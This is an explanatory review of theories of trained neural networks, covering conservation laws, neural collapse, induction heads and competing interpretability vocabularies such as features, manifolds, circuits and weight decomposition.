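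For longer cycles the eigenvectors are sines and cosines, the same waves that appear in modular addition. Karkada and colleagues found that the entries for months and years fall off roughly exponentially with distance. For a cycle of many evenly spaced words, the variance of the nth wave is then proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ sets how slowly the entries fall off. If σ is 1, the second wave has only 27 per cent of the first one's variance. This is why the first two principal components show a plain circle, while later ones add ripples. Years do not repeat, so their curve stays open.

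Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the circle would disappear if they deleted every entry that paired two months from statistics based on Wikipedia. In the resulting word embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, and the months' relations to these words were enough to restore the circle, but their relations to number words were not. When many words share the same seasonal pattern, deleting a few entries hardly affects the leading eigenvectors.

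The proofs cover only word embeddings. Representations in large language models have closely matching shapes, but these models also use context, which the theory leaves out. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder in later layers. The theory also doesn't show that a model calculates with the circle.

Even so, this is close to the kind of explanatory theory Seidenberg wanted, because it derives the circle from a general principle about learning and a fact about language. It also gives a reason why different networks would learn similar structure.

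### What training leaves unchanged

The data do not determine everything about a network. Consider a network with one hidden unit and no nonlinearity:

y = w2·w1·x

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the steps are infinitely small. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product w1w2, the weights change at the rates

dw1/dt = −g·w2

dw2/dt = −g·w1

Both w1² and w2² therefore change at the rate −2g·w1w2, and w1² − w2² never changes.

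Suppose the network has to learn y = 20x. If it starts with w1 = 3 and w2 = 0, w1² − w2² stays at 9 while the product w1w2 has to reach 20, so training ends at w1 = 5 and w2 = 4. If it starts with w1 = 0 and w2 = 3, w1² − w2² stays at −9 and training ends at w1 = 4 and w2 = 5. The two trained networks compute the same function, but an input of 1 produces a hidden activity of 5 in the first and 4 in the second. We can predict both activities from the starting weights without running the training.

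*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes such conservation laws as consequences of continuous symmetries. Here the symmetry is rescaling, as in the stretched adding network, and ReLU units have it too. For each ReLU unit, gradient flow conserves the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. For the first hidden unit, this difference is 0 in the original adding network and 99.99 in the stretched one. Gradient flow starting from weights near zero therefore could not reach the stretched network.

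Real training takes finite steps, so the law holds only approximately. In the one-unit network, a step with learning rate η multiplies w1² − w2² by 1 − η²g². Weight decay shrinks this difference towards zero, so with weak decay both starting points would eventually lead to weights of about 4.47, the square root of 20. This may be why weight decay made Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoders agree.

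### Regularities at the two ends of a network

Other regularities were first found by observation, such as neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020 in networks trained to classify inputs. Late in training, the last hidden layer produces nearly the same activations for every training example of a class, and the class averages end up equally far apart. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle. With C classes, the cosine similarity between any two averages, after subtracting the overall mean, is −1/(C − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes. Theorists later derived this arrangement for a standard loss function with a little weight decay.

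A completely collapsed last layer would contain little of what a researcher might want to know. Cats would be as far from dogs as from lorries. The last layers of two fully collapsed networks would also have a CKA of 1 on their training images, whatever features the earlier layers had used. In practice, classes become more distinct from layer to layer, so researchers can still learn from the earlier layers.

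The neural feature ansatz concerns the first layer. (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an equation.) Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that, after training,

W1ᵀW1 ∝ average over inputs of ∇f ∇fᵀ

where ∇f lists how strongly the output f responds to each input. The left side shows which input directions the first layer amplifies, and the right side shows which ones affect the network's output.

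For a network that outputs x1 + x2, ∇f is always (1, 1), so the right side is a matrix of ones. In the third adding network, W1ᵀW1 is 0.70 times that matrix, so the ansatz fits exactly. W1ᵀW1 is diag(1, 1) in the original network and diag(100, 1) in the stretched one, so the ansatz fits neither. Because all three networks compute the same function, the ansatz cannot follow from the function alone, and any explanation has to involve training. Simon and colleagues call it heuristic and inexact, although it often predicts the leading eigenvectors of W1ᵀW1 very well, for reasons theorists have only partly explained.

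### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. They want it to predict measurable properties of training, representations and weights from first principles. They offer five lines of evidence:

| Line of evidence | Example in neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases have exact solutions | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
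| Extreme cases are simpler | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple laws describe overall quantities | Error falls as a power of network size, data or computation | Kepler's laws |
| Training settings can be separated and understood | Choosing a learning rate on a small network and using it on a large one | The Reynolds number for fluid flow |
| The same phenomena recur across systems | Similar representations in different networks | Different materials behaving alike at phase transitions |

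The last line is the least secure, because it draws on the dispute over how far networks' representations converge.

Work on very wide networks shows that a network can learn a task while its hidden representations barely change. This "lazy" training occurs when the network's output is multiplied by a large enough constant, because tiny weight changes are then enough to learn the task. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a 200-unit network learning to imitate a three-unit one. With a small multiplier, the larger network's weights turned towards the directions used by the three units, but with a large one they hardly moved, although the error fell. An analysis of the lazy network's hidden layer would mostly find structure that existed before training.

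Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability, the search for features and circuits, to biology. Interpretability researchers would supply phenomena to explain, as they did with the waves in modular addition. Researchers in learning mechanics would work out when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as that features are directions or that a circuit occupies only a small part of a network. A third level, which Simon and colleagues compare to psychology, would be the study of a model's abilities and goals. They loosely relate the three levels to Marr's levels of analysis.

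This division of labour depends on a connection that does not yet exist. Simon and colleagues list formally defining a feature as an open problem, and say that no general solvable model is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs, as practical networks are. The established laws mostly concern overall quantities. For example, a conservation law can predict the scale of a hidden unit's activity, but not whether the unit responds to vowels.

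Simon and colleagues also answer the objection that decades of work have produced no theory, arguing that today's networks provide many new regularities to explain and that experiments on them are quick and easy to repeat. They respond to the objection that solvable models are far too simple compared with language models by arguing that partial theories are already useful, for example in setting learning rates. This is a fair defence of the research, but success in setting learning rates is not evidence that anyone will be able to derive a language model's mechanisms.

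Others argue that the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues think it needs both. The evidence here fits their view, because word statistics can account for the circle of months, and the scale of a hidden unit can depend on its starting weights.

They also respond to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They think AI is unlikely to solve the problem alone, and expect human experts to stay involved. Their stronger argument, which does not depend on that forecast, is that people need a theory they can understand if they are to oversee AI systems, whoever or whatever discovers it.

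## A vocabulary for stating theories of trained networks

A theory of trained networks needs terms for the things it is about, and researchers have not agreed on any. In the 1990s Goldsmith wanted them to name abstract properties of networks instead of particular units, but left open which properties. The results since then suggest four working tests for a candidate term:

1. Measurement: researchers can measure it without naming a particular unit. A statement about hidden unit 123 fails because the order of the units is arbitrary.
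2. Recurrence: it picks out something that also appears in independently trained networks.
3. Intervention: changing the thing it picks out changes the network's behaviour as the theory predicts. This excludes information that a probe can read but the network does not use.
4. Prediction: it tells researchers something about a network that nobody has examined yet. Otherwise it may only summarise the networks that suggested it.

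A term can pass these tests for one claim and fail them for another. An example is the induction head, perhaps the most studied mechanism in language models.

### The induction head

An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence the model has seen earlier in the same text. Suppose the text so far is "a b c a b", where each letter stands for a token, meaning a word or part of a word. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces how a transformer arrives at "c":

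1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "c" now also carries the information "preceded by b".
2. At the final "b", an induction head in a later layer puts its attention on the position marked "preceded by b", which is the position of "c".
3. The induction head copies "c" to the output, making it more likely as the next token.

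The procedure works for any tokens, so it does not depend on memorised pairs. Researchers first used the name loosely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, replaced this with a two-part definition based on a sequence of tokens that appears twice and is random so that knowledge of language cannot help. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying).

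Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write the usual score for prefix matching as

score = (1/L) Σ α(i, i − L + 1), for i from L + 1 to 2L

Here L is the length of the random sequence, usually 50, and α(i, j) is the share of the head's attention that goes to position j when it processes position i. A perfect head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

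The score's definition doesn't refer to any particular head or layer, so it passes the measurement test, but researchers still have to choose a cut-off. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3 per cent of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and that some reached 0.98. Other studies take the top 2 per cent of heads in each model, which would label some heads "induction heads" even in a network without any. The score also measures only prefix matching and leaves out copying, the other half of the definition. When *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that promote induction heads, a measure of prefix matching alone worked less well than one that included copying.

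Induction heads recur across models, but their location varies with the design. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads formed early in models of every size with more than one layer. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model that compresses the information its attention heads use, and found five induction heads among 192 heads, all in layer 12. Someone stating a theory of a new model can therefore expect it to have induction heads without knowing where they will be.

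### What induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, by which they meant that a model predicts the 500th token of a text better than the 50th. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads greatly reduced this improvement. The evidence for large models, which they rated as weaker, was mostly a correlation, since the heads formed in the same short period of training as most of the improvement.

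In-context learning can also mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activity encodes the task. They studied such tasks in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's activity with its average from prompts with correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

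Few heads ranked near the top on both measures, but the two scores were correlated, so removing induction heads also removed heads that were fairly good at encoding tasks. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the induction heads did substantial harm. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Much of the apparent contradiction arose because researchers used the same phrase for two different abilities.

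The balance also depends on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models that gain layers during training or run some layers repeatedly. These models relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did, especially late in a long text, but function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples.

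Induction heads might still be a necessary stage of development. Yin and Steinhardt saw many heads begin as induction heads and later become function-vector heads, but never the reverse. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this with a training method called HAPAX, which ignores the model's error on any token that it could have predicted by continuing an earlier matching pair. Such tokens made up 31.7 per cent of the total. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model continued random repeated sequences correctly 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. Ignoring the error on the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference.

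On 34 tasks that require the model to produce an answer rather than extract it from the prompt, HAPAX scored 19.5 per cent on average and the ordinary model 20.6. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples whose answers never matched the right one, HAPAX scored 22.1 and the ordinary model 15.1. Models therefore don't need the usual sudden appearance of induction heads for this kind of learning. However, HAPAX models still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones. The main comparison also used only one random seed for each kind of training.

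Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added repeated random sequences to the training text. This reliably raised induction scores in models with up to a billion parameters but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most harm in models trained only on natural text. A high induction score therefore shows that a head can copy, but not how much the model depends on that head.

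Induction heads also depend on other parts of the model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that identify which hidden pattern the text is following. Removing these heads made induction heads worse at learning that pattern. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) extends induction from copying a token to applying an operation. Given examples of addition in which every answer is one too high, several models infer "add one" and apply it to a new sum, using a structure similar to the induction circuit.

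### Predicting where and when they form

Aoyama and colleagues found that they could estimate how many tokens a model needs to train on before induction heads form:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. N is about 46 million with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The number of parameters, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion, made no significant difference, and the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. The constants come from a regression on trained models, so the correlation partly measures fit, but everything in the formula is known before training starts.

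*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) predicts the location of induction heads. It calculates from a head's weights, without running the model on any text, how closely the head's attention is tied to token positions. In each of four models, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30 per cent of heads least tied to position. Many other heads are also in that group, so the measure narrows the search but can't identify induction heads by itself.

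The term passes all four tests reasonably well as a claim that these heads continue repeated sequences, but it fails the intervention test as a claim that they are the main way language models learn from examples.

### Five candidate vocabularies

"Induction head" is one term, and a general theory would need many. Researchers have proposed several kinds of object for such terms to refer to:

| Vocabulary | What it can express | What it cannot express or settle |
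|---|---|---|
| Features as directions | Which properties a layer encodes, and what happens when one is added or removed | How the weights compute them |
| Features as curved manifolds | How a network represents and compares continuous quantities | Concepts that have no known scale |
| Circuits | Which parts and connections are enough for a behaviour | Whether two different circuits are two mechanisms |
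| Components of the weights | Which part of the weights each input needs, even when it spans several heads | Whether there is only one correct way to divide them |
| High-level causal variables | The steps of an algorithm, and the effect of changing one | Where the algorithm comes from, and how much work the alignment map does |

**Directions.** The direction that represents a feature can differ from the direction that reads it. Suppose a network represents feature A along (1, 0) and feature B along (1, 0.1), which are 6 degrees apart. To read A without interference from B, we need weights that give 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 0.1). These are (1, −10), at 84 degrees to the direction that represents A. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that this can happen in general, but not when the representing and reading vectors must both have length close to 1. Anyone who claims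 that two networks share a feature direction should therefore specify which direction they mean.

**Manifolds.** Some quantities do not lie along a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, determines when to break lines in fixed-width text. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. Counting a space, the word "tin" would bring the line to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model would have to start a new line.

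The average activity for each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of its variance, although a linear probe recovered the count from a single direction with an R² of 0.985. A learned dictionary divided the curve into ten features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Replacing the activity in the six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

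Both descriptions are accurate, but the curve makes the next step easier to explain. To detect that the line is nearly full, attention heads rotate one curve until it lines up with another at a fixed offset. For example, if counts went round a circle once every 50 characters, turning the circle by 36 degrees would add 5 to every count, moving 45 to where 50 had been. Describing the same comparison with separate features requires many small interactions, a burden Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". They acknowledge that the geometric approach takes a lot of work and suits quantities that researchers already know how to measure.

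Moving a model's activity gradually between two points on such a curve can also smoothly change its descriptions of colours or temperatures, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports. It is less certain that such curves recur for other quantities. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for them for four other quantities in three models. They found curves where the current token was enough to determine the quantity, but got higher-dimensional or incoherent results on tasks that required combining information from several positions or working out meaning. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) proposes a more general unit, a region of activity with a few directions of variation inside it.

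**Circuits.** Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that what counts as a circuit depends on the search method as well as on the network. When they repeated part of their copying study on subject–verb agreement, different circuits again worked almost equally well on one another's inputs. They recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. A theory stated in terms of those connections would depend less on the outcome of any single run.

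**Components of the weights.** *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues for parameter decomposition on the grounds that training writes mechanisms into the weights, so researchers should look for them there. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes to another. These parts must add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible. Removing any combination of the unneeded parts, even one chosen to do the most damage, must not change the output much.

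The original adding network, with h1 = x1, h2 = x2 and y = h1 + h2, shows what these requirements can do. We can split its first layer into two parts:

part 1: h1 = 0.5(x1 + x2), h2 = 0.5(x1 + x2)

part 2: h1 = 0.5(x1 − x2), h2 = −0.5(x1 − x2)

Part 2 always cancels at the output, so part 1 is enough for every input. The original network now looks much like the third network, which adds in its hidden layer, although switching off one hidden unit had distinguished them. Another split sends x1 + x2 to h1 alone and meets the same requirements. At least in this tiny case, the requirements determine what the necessary part takes from the input but not which hidden units receive it.

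Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Most of the components they found in attention layers were spread across several heads, including those that attend to the previous token. This is a problem for the term "induction head", which assumes that a head is the right unit. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the weights by hand to change the model's predictions about emotions in a predictable way. When they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they described the approach as more or less ready for larger models.

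### What "feature" means

Several of these vocabularies use the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions in activity and nodes in a circuit among its meanings, and attributes the variety to a genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the content of a representation and its vehicle. The content is what the representation is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the vehicle is the internal state that carries the content, such as a direction or a neuron. Two networks can represent the same content with different vehicles, as when two copies of a model differ by a rotation of their internal states. A researcher who reports that a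 feature is universal should say whether its content or its vehicle recurs across networks.

The distinction removes some confusion but doesn't explain what gives a vehicle its content, which is the harder problem. A direction that responds to pictures of cats might represent cats or anything cat-shaped. Williams and colleagues ask whether a vehicle's content comes from its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other vehicles. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) suggests defining features through the mechanisms in the weights instead.

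Even if researchers agreed on a definition of a feature, they could still make different claims about one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, allow researchers to change the sentiment of the output, or carry the model's own judgement of sentiment. Each claim needs its own test. For example, using a feature to change the output's sentiment does not show that the model normally uses that feature to judge sentiment.

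### Human concepts and new words

Most researchers begin with human concepts, such as nouns, truth or "for" loops, and look for them in a network. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that this encourages people to see what they expect. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a review was positive and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

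They also argue that some machine concepts have no human name. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. A good new word should be general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim favour new words even if people can already describe any concept in a longer phrase, because long phrases are hard to combine, whereas "house" gives us "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also expect the gap between machine concepts and ours to widen once machines surpass people, although others object that it will narrow as models improve. The evidence on representational similarity gives some support to both views. Vision and language models agree on broad categories much more than on details, so human words may be adequate for the categories but misleading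 for the details.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. They added a word to its vocabulary, used it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and paired these with answers that had some property, such as being short or flattering. Training adjusted only the numbers that represent the new word. They scored each word by

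(score with the new word − normal score) / (score of the training answers − normal score)

The average for seven properties was 92 per cent. The researchers then asked the model what the words meant and replaced the words with its explanations in new requests. Explanations compiled from a questionnaire achieved 83 per cent, and the first single-word synonyms achieved 25 per cent.

In one strange explanation, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 37 sentences to 4. This is some evidence that a machine concept can recur in another model, but both models come from Google and may have learned it from similar data.

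New words do less well on the other tests. The experiments measured outputs, and a word can control a behaviour without identifying the mechanism behind it. Most of the words also began with a property that people had chosen. One exception was a word that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained on the answers a Gemma model itself rated most highly. The model rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked to be extremely "good" in this sense, and 3.2 when asked to be extremely "not good".

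### Levels of mechanism

Williams and colleagues also think researchers should draw on the philosophy of science. On the account they favour, a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. For example, a neuron's firing is one step in how a brain works, and the opening and closing of ion channels explains the firing, but neither level is more real than the other. Studying mechanisms also involves studying behaviour, because behaviour defines what needs explaining, and unusual errors can suggest that a system uses a particular algorithm.

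They therefore reject the search for a single correct way to divide a network. Larger dictionaries often split a feature into narrower ones. This would be a failure only if there were a single correct list of features. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to find a network's actual mechanisms, but they also note that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy examples.

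This pluralism fits the adding network, which can be divided differently using two vocabularies, neither of which is wrong about its outputs. But usefulness for one purpose can be a weak standard. Korznikov and colleagues' restricted dictionaries met it because they were useful for changing a single fact in a model. An arbitrary division would be less likely to pass if each term also had to recur and to predict something about new networks.

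### Whether a compact vocabulary is possible

Suppes worried that very large networks are computationally irreducible. If he was right, any small set of terms will leave something out. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the hope of reading a network's weights like a computer program, with each part meaning the same thing in every context. Superposition is an obstacle to this because the features a neuron contributes to vary with context.

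Some researchers would respond by trying to map every feature and circuit. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that this would be enough. Biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but this has not been enough to understand how it works. It is also unclear where an exact description should stop, since a network's circuits can be described further in terms of its code, the silicon that runs it and the atoms in the silicon. These are good reasons to want abstractions, but they do not show that accurate ones exist.

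Gurnee and colleagues found unusually clear structure in the line-breaking task and suggest that this is because language models do the task often and well. Compact descriptions may therefore be available for the tasks a model does most often and best, but not for others. Yin and Steinhardt found that the relative importance of induction and function-vector heads changed with model size, so a vocabulary developed on small models may need new terms for large ones.

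A small vocabulary could still describe a lot if its terms can be combined as words can. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested this with three new words, one each for answers that were short, contained more numbers, or were more probable according to a stronger model. They chose properties that tend to conflict. Used alone, the words worked 74, 97 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively. When a request used all three, they worked 39, 47 and 67 per cent of the time. Their combined score was 0.48, compared with 0.39 when the prompt gave examples instead.
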